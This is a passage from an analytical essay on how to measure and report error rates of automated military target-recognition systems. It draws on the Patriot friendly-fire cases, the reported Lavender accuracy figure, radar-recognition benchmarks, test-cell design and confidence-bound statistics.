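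None of these figures is exact. With only eleven engagements, the 18 percent has bounds of about 3 and 47 percent, each at 95 percent confidence. Sorties are a rough substitute for encounters, because some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. Even so, 18 percent and 1 in 20,000 differ mostly because the first divides the 2 errors by engagements and the second divides them by sorties. With the same 9 missiles engaged and 41,000 sorties flown, friendly aircraft would have made up only 1 percent of engagements if the error rate per sortie had been about 1 in 450,000.

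The Defense Science Board attributed the shootdowns to a complex chain of failures, of which classification was only one part, and often there was too little data to establish the exact cause. The radio system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. Patriot's operating protocol was also largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. This suited heavy missile attacks, when many of the objects on the screen are missiles and hesitation is dangerous. Over Iraq almost everything on the screen was friendly, so the same readiness to fire put friendly aircraft at greater risk and gave less protection in return. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

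According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot's automated logic could misclassify aircraft and missiles, but software upgrades did not fully fix this and operator training did not cover it. Crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse the two. The Board still judged Patriot's missile defense in the war "a substantial success", which was correct when measured by the miss rate.

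### The 90 percent reported for Lavender

Lavender, a system that Israel's military reportedly used in Gaza, rates people from surveillance data and lists them for human officers to use. It is not weapon perception, because it does not guide a munition or observe people through a camera. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) classes it as a data processing system, not an autonomous weapon. Its accuracy figure is still relevant because people often quote it without asking what it is a percentage of.

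Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. According to the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), this rate came from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found it right about 90 percent of the time.

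The 90 percent is an estimate of precision, because everyone in the sample was someone Lavender had marked. It does not measure how many militants the system missed, or the chance that an uninvolved resident ends up on the list. If 10 percent of the 37,000 people marked were wrongly marked, that is 3,700 people. The system reportedly rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, so about 1 uninvolved resident in 600 would have been on the list. A spokesman could therefore report that the system spared 99.8 percent of uninvolved people, using the same list that a critic could call wrong one time in ten.

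The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* reads the error rate in this way and concludes that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified. But applying the sample's error rate to the full list assumes that the threshold stayed the same. One officer told Abraham that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it was short of targets, and that the number of people marked kept changing with the threshold. Lowering a threshold normally lowers precision, so the number of people misidentified may be higher than 3,700.

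Sampling error matters less here than uncertainty about what the checkers counted as correct. With 30 errors in a sample of 300, for example, the upper 95 percent bound would be about 13 percent. The officers described the criterion as affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing. One of them called this "a vague boundary" and asked whether it included people who help Hamas without a salary, or who have left. Another source said that the training data for militants included civil defense workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted it as correct when the system marked a civil defense worker.

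Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, was trained on suspected militants and a large number of unlabeled people. Without a group of people known to be uninvolved, nobody can directly count how many such people the software marks.

In its reply to the Guardian, Israel's military disputed the account and denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called the supposed system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that it was not a list of operatives cleared for attack and that analysts must examine each target independently. The reply gave no accuracy figure. Abraham's sources said that for junior suspects the only check was often that the target was a man, a check that would leave every wrongly marked man on the list. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes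 that outsiders cannot settle what is true in the reports without full access to the military's systems.

Even a sound precision figure would not measure the total harm. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a commentary fiercely critical of the campaign, argues that more accurate strikes can allow vastly more of them. The arithmetic is right, whatever one thinks of the rest of the commentary. If an army halves the share of its attacks that are wrong but carries out three times as many attacks, the number of wrong attacks rises by half.

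### Test labels and lawful targets

All of these rates depend on someone knowing the right answer. For the munition, testers label each self-propelled gun "target" and each truck "non-target". The objection is that the law protects people and objects for reasons a camera may not be able to see, so a trial can measure agreement with the testers' labels very precisely without measuring how well the munition identifies lawful targets.

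A surrendering crew is not a lawful target, and neither is a soldier too badly wounded to fight. An armored vehicle may be serving as an ambulance, and an old army truck may belong to a farmer. Conversely, a civilian truck may be carrying shells to the front. Under the legal test Trumbull sets out, an object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Some objects, such as tanks, are military by nature, while others, such as bridges, qualify only through their location, purpose or use, and a bridge's use can change without changing how it looks.

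The effect on the figures can be large. Take the 480 declarations from the trial with 500 guns, and suppose that in use the crew of one gun in 20 is surrendering. About 24 of the 475 guns declared would then not be lawful targets. Adding the 5 trucks makes 29 wrongful attacks, 24 of which the trial would have scored as correct. Precision measured against lawful targets is 94 percent instead of 99, and improving the software's ability to tell guns from trucks would not close that gap.

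The objection is even stronger for people. Altiorem's *The use of the Lavender in Gaza and the law of targeting* says that facial recognition may help to verify who someone is but cannot determine that person's legal status. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection of civilians will weaken as states accept probabilistic outputs "as substitutes for legal assessment".

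Developers can respond by claiming only that the munition recognizes self-propelled guns, not that it recognizes lawful targets. Testers can agree on whether an object has a barrel and tracks, and a camera can record these features. A commander would then decide whether guns in the area are lawful targets, based on the location, the time and the state of the fighting. This approach works well for equipment that is military by nature, which Trumbull notes seldom changes status. It works badly for trucks and buildings, and it does not work at all for a system like Lavender, because membership of an armed group is not an object type.

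Some of the missing information is visible. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* proposes software that recognizes protected symbols. Testers could label white flags and red crosses separately and report a miss rate for each in snow. This would address only part of the problem, because a crew may have no flag to wave, and failing to find a symbol does not show that an object is a lawful target.

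The narrower claim is honest, but it leaves the commander to judge whether the guns are lawful targets, with no data to help. The share that are not may be close to zero in the first week of an offensive and much higher when a collapsing army's crews are surrendering. The munition may take an hour to find a gun, and by then the commander's judgment is an hour old. No crew surrenders on a test range, so a trial there cannot estimate how often that judgment will be wrong.

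## Dividing the conditions of use

A claim about trucks on snow, in daylight and at a steep viewing angle specifies three conditions and omits hundreds, from the wind speed to the color of the trucks. Somebody has to decide which conditions define the cells. If they choose poorly, a cell's average can hide a high error rate in some of its cases, just as an overall average can.

### Three tests for a factor

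A factor is anything that varies between encounters and might affect the result. Its levels are the values that testers distinguish, such as clear, rain and snow for weather. Candidate factors for the imagined munition fall into six groups.

| Group | Example | How testers can vary it | How a user would know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Tarpaulins on trucks | Cover some of the trucks | Recent reconnaissance, at best |
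| Surroundings | Field, woodland or town | Choose the site | Map |
| Sensor | Dirt on the lens | Soil the lens | Inspection before launch |
| Geometry | Viewing angle, distance | Set the flight path | The munition's navigation data |
| Weather | Snow, fog | Wait for it or simulate it | Forecast and local reports |
| Human procedures | A focus check before launch | Use crews who do and don't check | The crew's launch log |

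A factor should define cells if it passes three tests.

1. It changes the error rate. If the software mistakes red and green trucks for guns equally often, splitting the trial by color wastes encounters.
2. Testers can measure its effect in trials. They can wait for snow, but they can't reproduce the smoke and wreckage of a month-long battle. A factor that fails this test belongs among the limits of the claim.
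3. The user can observe it before or during use. A rate for each level is no help to a commander who cannot tell which level applies.

Tarpaulins pass the first two tests and may fail the third. Suppose the software mistakes 3 percent of uncovered trucks for guns, and 20 percent of covered ones. The overall error rate would be 4.7 percent in a trial with one truck in ten covered, and 11.5 percent with half of them covered. Testers still have to include covered trucks, but as variation within each cell, and they have to state the proportion covered when they report the result. If nobody can estimate that proportion on the road, the cautious figure is 20 percent.

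### Standard and extended conditions

Research on automatic target recognition, which uses software to find and identify military objects in sensor data, has long separated easy conditions from hard ones. Its best-known test data come from MSTAR, a US military program of the 1990s that published radar images of ten vehicles, including the 2S1 self-propelled gun and the ZIL-131 truck. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path and works at night and through cloud.

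Under standard operating conditions, the test images closely resemble the training images. In the usual MSTAR version, researchers train on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees, meaning the radar looks down at 17 degrees below the horizontal, and test on images taken at 15 degrees. Extended operating conditions deliberately depart from the training images, for example with a steeper angle, a different version of the same tank or a partly hidden vehicle. Keydel, Lee and Moore warned in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (1996) that such changes can profoundly alter how a target looks to radar.

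*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) compares the published methods. Average accuracy was 96.5 and 99.1 percent on two common standard set-ups with ten vehicles. Methods trained at 17 degrees averaged 98.15 percent at 30 degrees but only 76.32 percent at 45 degrees, where individual methods ranged from 36 to 92 percent. The drop at 45 degrees is worse than it looks, because the tests at 30 and 45 degrees used just three vehicles, so guessing would score about 33 percent instead of 10.

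The labels "standard" and "extended" are not very informative, because each covers many different test conditions. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf count more than 17 standard set-ups in the MSTAR literature and more than 33 extended ones. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes ten test missions, named from "benign" to "hard", that a US Air Force laboratory released in 2003. The hard mission adds a truck, a bulldozer and clutter such as small buildings. But all ten missions exclude angles steeper than 17 degrees, the condition in which the surveyed methods did worst. A developer who reports good results under extended conditions should list those conditions.

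### New scenes and new angles

MSTAR is now so easy that it no longer separates good methods from better ones. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, judge it close to saturation and add that models trained under standard conditions often do worse outside them. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a harder benchmark with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Each of its extended tests changes one condition, so the results give a rough ranking of how much each condition affects performance.

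| Condition changed | Training images | Test images | Best accuracy of ten methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random 70 percent | Other 30 percent | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency | X band | Ku band | 89.2% |
| Polarization (orientation of the radar waves) | One setting | Three others | 84.6% |
| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% |
| Scene | Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
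| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | A 60° range | The other 300° | 29.0% |

Part of each drop may come from less training data. The scene test used 19,584 training images, compared with 68,091 in the standard test. But the frequency test used only 27,711 and still reached 89.2 percent accuracy, so the amount of data cannot explain most of the difference. The ranking also does not measure the effect of weather, because the team recorded most of its images on calm, dry nights. Accuracy here means picking the right one of 40 vehicle types, so confusing two models of truck counts as an error, although it would do no harm in the munition.

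A network can also score well without using the vehicle's part of the image. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on MSTAR images with the vehicle blanked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground around the edge. The network still identified the correct vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The ground differed in some way between vehicles, and the details of the image collection that might explain the difference are not public.

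On the newer benchmark, Shaya's network got 96.8 percent right on scenes like those in training and 22.8 percent on new ones. Showing it only the vehicle raised accuracy on new scenes to 30.8 percent, so the background had caused some of the errors, but this recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. In a city or a wood, nearby objects also hide parts of the vehicle and add their own radar echoes. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, scoring 16.8 percent on new scenes. Labeling a cell "woodland" is therefore risky if the test images come from the same wood as the training images. Testers should use sites that the developer has never imaged.

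The viewing angle passes all three tests, and Shaya measured its effect while holding the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. The Air Force test of 2021, which changed several things at once, could not isolate this effect. Two things follow for drawing cells:

- Equal steps in angle are not equally hard. Going from 30 to 45 degrees left accuracy at 71.0 percent, while going from 45 to 60 left it at 41.6. Cells should be narrower where accuracy changes faster.
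- The angle alone is not enough, because what matters is its distance from the angles in the training data. The developer has to disclose those, and for each type of vehicle.

Another of Shaya's experiments shows why the conditions need to be divided by vehicle type. In it, 30 types had training images at 60 degrees and 10 had them only at 15. Tested at 60 degrees, the network correctly identified 68.6 percent of images of the 30 types but only 9.0 percent of images of the other 10. It misidentified 89.5 percent of the images of those 10 types as one of the 30. When no type had training images at 60 degrees, accuracy had been 22.4 percent, so adding them for most types made the network worse at recognizing the rest. An army that has photographed a new enemy gun only from the ground could have the same problem, and a cell defined by angle alone would not reveal it.

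### The operational design domain

Makers of automated vehicles also have to list the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as certain kinds of road, speeds, weather and hours of the day. They call these conditions the operational design domain. A company might restrict its cars to the mapped streets of one city, to speeds below 40 miles per hour and to weather without snow.

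Writing limits in terms that somebody can check, and treating everything unlisted as excluded, suits weapons well. Other parts of the idea transfer badly. A car company picks its city and can drive there for months before taking passengers, whereas a munition has to be used wherever the war is. An enemy also gains by pushing a weapon outside its domain, while nobody on the road gains by doing this to a car. A developer can write "snow" into a design domain without having tested in snow. The tested envelope includes only cells for which trials have shown an adequate confidence bound, so it may be much smaller than the design domain.

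*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* shows how researchers look for the edges of such a domain. In a simulator, a car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour while five object-detection models each gave a probability that the sign was there. The average probability had to reach 0.75 before the car was within its dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 meters. The researchers tested every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction, for a total of 972 scenarios. A second round of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and added obstacles such as bushes and graffiti.

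Among the weather factors, fog and a low sun, including darkness, reduced detection the most. Detection also failed in clear weather. When an ambulance partly hid the sign under a clear sky, the average detection probability was almost zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only when the car was within about 13.5 meters. On a real road at 25 miles per hour, with a person standing in front of the sign, all five models missed it until the car was inside its 19-meter stopping distance. Limits written only in terms of weather would have permitted both approaches. Obstruction is also hard for a user to observe in advance, so the trials within every cell have to include it.

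The simulator's weather is simplified, and the study measured scores rather than error rates. With one scenario for each combination, it can show that fog is worse than cloud, but not how often the models miss a sign in fog. The researchers regard the "combinatorial explosion" as a basic limitation because it kept them from adding factors or using finer levels.

### Covering 243 combinations in 11 runs

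Five factors at three levels each make 3⁵ = 243 cells. With 200 trucks in each cell, as in the trial over snow, testers would need 48,600 encounters, and as many again with guns to measure the miss rate. A sixth factor would triple both numbers. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists ten factors for weather alone and others for terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces, and puts the total at "billions to trillions of combinations". Twenty factors at three levels each would make about 3.5 billion.

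Software testers often handle this with a pairwise covering design, a short list of runs in which every level of each factor occurs at least once with every level of each other factor. Five factors form 10 pairs, and each pair has 9 combinations of levels, which makes 90 combinations to cover. One run covers 10 of them, so the list needs at least 9 runs. In practice it takes about a dozen. This list for the munition has 11.

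| Run | Weather | Light | Angle | Background | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Shallow | Field | Near |
| 2 | Clear | Dusk | Medium | Woodland | Far |
| 3 | Snow | Day | Medium | Woodland | Middle |
| 4 | Rain | Night | Shallow | Woodland | Middle |
| 5 | Rain | Dusk | Steep | Field | Middle |
| 6 | Rain | Dusk | Medium | Town | Near |
| 7 | Clear | Night | Steep | Town | Middle |
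| 8 | Rain | Day | Steep | Town | Far |
| 9 | Snow | Dusk | Shallow | Town | Far |
| 10 | Snow | Night | Medium | Field | Far |
| 11 | Snow | Night | Steep | Woodland | Near |

Such a list is good for finding faults that occur every time. If the software crashes whenever it is dark and snowing, runs 10 and 11 will both reveal it. But an error that occurs in 3 percent of encounters has only about a 6 percent chance of appearing in at least one of the two runs. After a single correct result in a cell, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the error rate is 95 percent, so the result is compatible with almost any error rate.

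The list also leaves out most combinations of three conditions. Snow occurs with daylight in run 3 and with a steep angle in run 11, and daylight occurs with a steep angle in run 8. No run combines all three, so none tests the cell in the claim about trucks on snow. If the munition fails only in that cell, all 11 runs may succeed.

A covering design is still a sensible first step because it is cheap and may reveal faults that the developer should fix before anyone pays for thousands of encounters. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends a similar progression, in which testers list all relevant inputs and outputs, note which factors they cannot control or randomize, and build a test matrix within those constraints. They then test in sequence, using each round's results to plan the next, and alternate broad simulation with a few realistic trials that check the simulation.

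The guidebook also correctly warns that repeating exactly the same conditions does not characterize a system across its range of use, but estimating an error rate takes more than one encounter per cell. Testers therefore need many different encounters within each cell, such as 200 different trucks on different stretches of snowy road. Few programs can do this for 243 cells, so testers have to drop factors, merge levels or share data between neighboring cells, which requires further assumptions.

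### How large a cell should be

The Department of Defense guidebook notes that coverage becomes harder when testers define input variables at too high or too low a level. A cell called "bad weather" is too coarse if the munition mistakes 1 percent of trucks for guns in drizzle and 9 percent in snow. The cell's error rate would then depend on the mix of drizzle and snow, just as an overall error rate depends on the mix of conditions.

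If cells are too fine, each contains too few trials to give a useful bound. If testers split 200 trucks evenly among 40 cells, each cell gets five, and even five correct results out of five give an upper 95 percent bound of 45 percent on the error rate. Users may also be unable to tell the cells apart. A commander can find out whether there is snow on the ground, but probably not whether it is 4 or 6 centimeters deep.

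A cell is worth splitting when the error rates in its two parts differ enough to change the decision to use the weapon, and when the user can tell which part applies. This requires a rough estimate of the rates, so the first division has to rely on engineering knowledge and small preliminary trials.

### Factors nobody thought of

No list of factors is complete. Wise and colleagues divided the MSTAR images by target, clutter and angle, but assumed that it made no significant difference whether an image came from the 1995 collection in Alabama or the 1996 collection in Florida. That assumption may have been reasonable for their purpose, but testers should now check it, because a network can learn a great deal from the ground around the vehicles.

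Users can also introduce new factors. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb. It was designed for fixed targets such as buildings, but crews later learned to use it against moving vehicles. Testers planning trials for the original purpose would have had no reason to include target speed.

Testers can't list conditions they haven't thought of, but they can make them easier to discover by recording the date, site, crew and equipment for every encounter. These records are useful even when none of the items defines a cell, because they can be searched for patterns later. Testers can also repeat Shaya's check with the vehicle blanked out, which takes one extra training run. If the software still does well, it is using a cue the testers did not intend.

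### Cells drawn after the results

Looking for patterns after the test can also mislead, because error rates will differ between cells by chance. Suppose the munition's false-target rate is 5 percent in every cell, and testers fly it past 400 trucks, 20 in each of 20 cells. The chance of no errors in a given cell is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so around seven cells will have no errors. One or two others will probably have three or more, an observed rate of at least 15 percent.

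A developer who sees these results could restrict the claim to the seven perfect cells and report no errors in 140 encounters. The usual formula would then give an upper 95 percent bound of about 2 percent, less than half the true rate. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula is valid only if the testers chose the cells without knowing the results. Dropping only the two worst cells is a milder form of the same mistake, and it is easier to defend because a developer can always find some reason to call a condition such as dusk in light rain unrepresentative.

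Testers should therefore write down the cells, and the rule for merging them, before the first flight. They can still investigate patterns they notice afterwards. If all the trucks mistaken for guns turn out to have had tarpaulins, for example, the effect may well be real. To find out, testers should fly past a fresh set of covered and uncovered trucks and base the new error rates on those encounters alone.

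## How many trials one condition needs

Flying past a small, fresh set of covered trucks reveals little about the software's error rate. Software that mistakes one truck in ten for a gun would still get ten trucks in a row right about 35 percent of the time. The number of trials a condition needs depends on the error rate the evaluator wants to rule out, the confidence level and the number of errors that occur. Testers can calculate this number before the first flight.

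### Trials without an error

Suppose the evaluator wants to rule out a false-target rate of 5 percent or more in one cell. Let p be that rate and n the number of independent encounters with trucks. Software with an error rate of p gets each truck right with probability 1 − p, and all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a confidence level C, this probability must be no more than 1 − C, so that software as bad as that would rarely have a clean run. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

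n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

which testers round up to the next whole number. With C = 0.95 and p = 0.05, the result is 58.4, so the trial needs 59 trucks. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, used the same formula to size tests of software that estimates the age of shoppers, where the serious error is to pass a child as an adult. They also cite an engineering study that argues for 14 trials at 90 percent reliability and 90 percent confidence. The formula gives 22, so anyone who gets by with fewer must be relying on an extra assumption, and a reader should ask what it is.

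An error during the trial raises the number. If the plan allows one error, bad software can pass in two ways, with no errors or with exactly one, and the two probabilities together must stay below 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

Showing that the error rate is below 5 percent takes 93 trucks if the system makes one error, 34 more than if it makes none. The table lists the number of trials needed at 95 percent confidence.

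| Error rate to exclude | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The first column is close to 3 divided by the error rate, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A limit ten times stricter therefore needs ten times as many encounters, so this kind of trial cannot show that errors are very rare. A jump like the one between columns also appears under a different model. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a 2022 paper that uses a Bayesian model and allows for dependence between tests, found that one more failure by a driverless car significantly raises the number of test runs needed.

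The plan with 59 trucks needs the fewest trials, but good software is also most likely to fail it. Software with a true error rate of 1 percent, a fifth of the maximum allowed, has a 55 percent chance of passing this plan, which permits no errors. Its chance rises to 76 percent with 93 trucks and one permitted error, and to 87 percent with 124 trucks and two. A developer who expects an occasional error should choose one of the longer plans, and has to do so before the trial starts.

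### From a count of errors to a bound

After the trial, the evaluator needs an upper bound on the true error rate, given the number of errors observed. The usual exact method is the Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934, which gave the 5.8 percent in the trial over snow. Suppose the munition declares 3 of 200 trucks to be guns, an observed rate of 1.5 percent. The bound is the highest true rate that could still plausibly have produced so few errors.

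1. Take a candidate rate, such as 3 percent, and calculate the chance of 3 errors or fewer in 200 encounters. It is 14.7 percent, so a true rate of 3 percent is quite compatible with the result.
2. Try a higher rate. At 5 percent the chance is only 0.9 percent, low enough to reject that rate.
3. Find the rate at which the chance is exactly 5 percent. It is 3.83 percent, and this is the upper 95 percent bound.

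At an error rate of 3.83 percent, the chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors in 200 encounters are 0.04, 0.32, 1.28 and 3.36 percent, which add up to 5 percent. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) gives the bound directly as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters X + 1 and n − X, for X errors in n encounters. For 3 errors in 200 encounters, the spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, 4, 197) returns 0.0383. With no errors, the bound at confidence level C simplifies to 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n), which is the zero-error formula solved for p.

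The Clopper-Pearson method is called "exact" because, whatever the true rate, its bound is right in at least 95 percent of repetitions of the whole test. This guarantee makes the margin wider. Thulin calculated that a two-sided interval 5 percentage points wide takes about 40 more trials with Clopper-Pearson than with a common approximate method.

The main alternatives give these upper 95 percent bounds for two trials.

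| Method | 3 errors in 200 | 0 errors in 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Wilson | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 3.5% | 3.2% |

Wilson's method replaces the exact probabilities with a bell curve. A Bayesian method starts from a prior, a description of which error rates seemed likely before the trial, and updates it with the results. The uniform prior gives equal weight to all rates from 0 to 100 percent, while the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near either end.

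The differences are small for 3 errors in 200 but not for a trial with no errors. If the true rate were 3.5 percent, about 12 percent of trials with 59 trucks would have no errors, and in each of those the Jeffreys bound of 3.2 percent would be too low. A method said to be right 95 percent of the time would then be right only 88 percent of the time. Defenders of approximate methods reply that a method need only be right 95 percent of the time on average over all possible error rates. They add that the methods fall short mostly at rates near 0 and 100 percent, which few people look at, but any munition fit for use has an error rate near 0.

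Wilson's method has a similar weakness when only an upper bound matters. Thulin leaves the one-sided version out of the comparison because it performs very poorly, and *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) notes that the method looks better in the usual plots of two-sided intervals than in plots of one-sided ones. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) considers Wilson a good general choice and reserves Clopper-Pearson for cases where being conservative is essential. Approving a weapon is such a case, but Wilson is reasonable for tracking two-sided intervals from one software version to the next. A Bayesian bound makes sense when real earlier evidence informs the prior, provided the developer publishes the prior and shows how much the result depends on it.

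The Wald interval, the textbook formula that adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, is best avoided. After a run with no errors, it gives an interval for the error rate from 0 to 0. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated classifiers that are right 95 percent of the time and found that with 20 trials the 95 percent Wald interval contained the true rate only 66 percent of the time.

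A requirement such as "no more than 5 percent" needs only an upper bound, because a low error rate is no reason to reject the munition. A two-sided interval suits an analyst who also wants to know how low the rate could be, for instance to judge whether snow is worse than rain. It splits the 5 percent risk of missing the true rate between its two ends, so its upper end is higher than a one-sided bound. For 3 errors in 200, the two-sided 95 percent interval runs from 0.3 to 4.3 percent. Excluding a 5 percent error rate with a two-sided interval takes 72 trucks without an error, compared with 59 for a one-sided bound. If a claim gives "95 percent confidence" without specifying one-sided or two-sided, the reader can't tell which was used.

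### What 95 percent confidence does not mean

The technical paper *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (2023) makes this mistake when it defines confidence as the probability that the actual reliability is at least the stated figure. That probability also depends on how many of the munitions that developers submit are good.

Suppose 100 designs each face 59 trucks and pass if they make no errors. Ninety are bad designs with a false-target rate of 5 percent, and ten are good designs with a rate of 1 percent. On average, between four and five of the bad designs pass, along with between five and six of the good ones. About 44 percent of the designs that pass are therefore bad, even though for each one we can correctly calculate, with 95 percent confidence, that its error rate is below 5 percent.

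The trial was still useful, because a clean run is about 11 times as likely from a good design as from a bad one. The share of good designs rose from 10 percent before the trial to 56 percent among those that passed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this kind of ratio the main measure of a test's value. The ratio shows how much harder similar rates are to separate. A clean run of 299 trials excludes a failure rate of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, but it takes 458 clean trials to shift the odds tenfold in favor of half a percent over 1 percent.

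### Many frames from few passes

All of these formulas require independent encounters. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labeled video frames and wants to use that number as n. The frames come from 40 passes, each over a different truck, with 250 frames per pass. The software mislabels 100 frames, or 1 percent. If the frames were independent, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.2 percent. But all 100 errors come from two passes, 86 from one and 14 from the other.

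Survey statisticians have a correction for this. The within-pass correlation, ρ, is the share of all the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between passes. It is 0 if frames from the same pass are no more alike than frames from different passes, and 1 if every frame in a pass has the same outcome. For m frames per pass, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of frames by it gives the effective sample size. In this example ρ is about 0.3, so the design effect is 1 + 249 × 0.3 = 75.7, and the 10,000 frames are worth about 132 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1.2 to about 3.9 percent.

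Recording 500 frames per pass would double the total to 20,000 but raise the effective sample size by less than one. Flying 80 passes with 125 frames each would keep the total at 10,000 and raise the effective sample size to 262. Anglin found the same pattern for software that classifies texts, with several texts from each person. With 400 texts and a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error was 4.3 percentage points at 10 texts per person and 9.3 points at 50.

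Testers can estimate ρ from the results. They calculate the error share in each pass, measure how much those shares vary, and divide by the variation that independent frames would produce. This ratio is the design effect, about 76 in the example. They should calculate it separately for guns and trucks, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does for correct and incorrect answers. Otherwise, a difference in error share between guns and trucks looks like correlation within passes.

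An estimate from a few passes is unreliable, so Anglin also adjusts for the number of groups. With 40 passes the adjustment lowers the effective sample size from 132 to about 126, but with five passes it would remove around 40 percent of the effective sample size. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person, nominal 95 percent intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value only about 65 percent of the time. The corrected bound is approximate and lacks Clopper-Pearson's guarantee. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) warns that effective sample size matches the variance only to a first approximation and is not an exact replacement for n.

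That paper also shows that a dataset's effective sample size can depend on the quantity being estimated. In one of its experiments, 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. The munition's effective sample size of 132 applies only to the share of bad frames. The false-target rate per encounter has 40 trials, one for each truck. If the long run of bad frames led the munition to declare one truck a gun, the observed rate is 2.5 percent and the upper bound is about 11 percent, nearly ten times the bound that the 10,000 frames seemed to support.

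### Bootstrapping by pass

Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. To bootstrap by pass, a computer draws 40 passes at random from the 40 recorded, putting each back before the next draw, so some passes appear several times and others not at all. Each draw includes all the frames from that pass. The computer calculates the error rate, repeats this process thousands of times and takes the 95th percentile of the error rates as the upper bound. Drawing individual frames instead would treat the 10,000 frames as independent and make the estimate look more precise than it is.

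For the 40 passes, the bootstrap bound is about 2.7 percent, which is probably too low. The worst pass is missing from 36 percent of the resamples, and no resample can contain a kind of failure that the trial never recorded. After a trial without errors, the bound is zero. Anglin found that resampling whole groups fell short of 95 percent coverage at about 30 texts per person. Coverage was roughly right after adding an artificial group with one right and one wrong answer and also resampling within each group. The corrected formulas are simpler for a plain error rate, and bootstrapping is more useful for measures without a formula of their own, such as scores that combine precision with the miss rate.

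### A sixth truck

Separate passes can also fail to be independent. Suppose the munition makes 40 passes over each of five trucks and never mistakes one for a gun. If all 200 passes are independent, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.5 percent. But if the software either always or never mistakes a given truck for a gun, the other 39 passes over each truck only repeat the result of the first. The trial then amounts to five independent trials, and the upper bound for a sixth truck is 45 percent.

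Whether that matters depends on what the munition will meet. Anglin asks whether the test data are a sample of the cases to come or all of them. If an enemy had only five vehicles and testers had flown over every one, 40 passes over each would be good evidence. But civilian trucks come in far more varieties than any test range holds, so testers should spend the budget on borrowing more trucks rather than flying more passes. They should also keep any truck that appears in the training images out of the test, because the software may have learned that truck's peculiarities.

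A cell's bound applies to the average over the encounters sampled. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) divided the distance between a car and an obstacle into bins and calculated a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate in each. Detection also changes with distance inside a bin, so they widened each interval by an estimate of that change. In a simulation where they knew the truth, the unwidened intervals led to a correct range for the car's safety only when the bins were very small. If a munition is tested mostly at the near edge of a distance band, the bound could be sound for the test even though the error rate is much higher at the far edge. Testers can reduce this problem by drawing distances at random across the band, and a reader can check for it by asking for the distance of every encounter.

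### Stopping when the results look good

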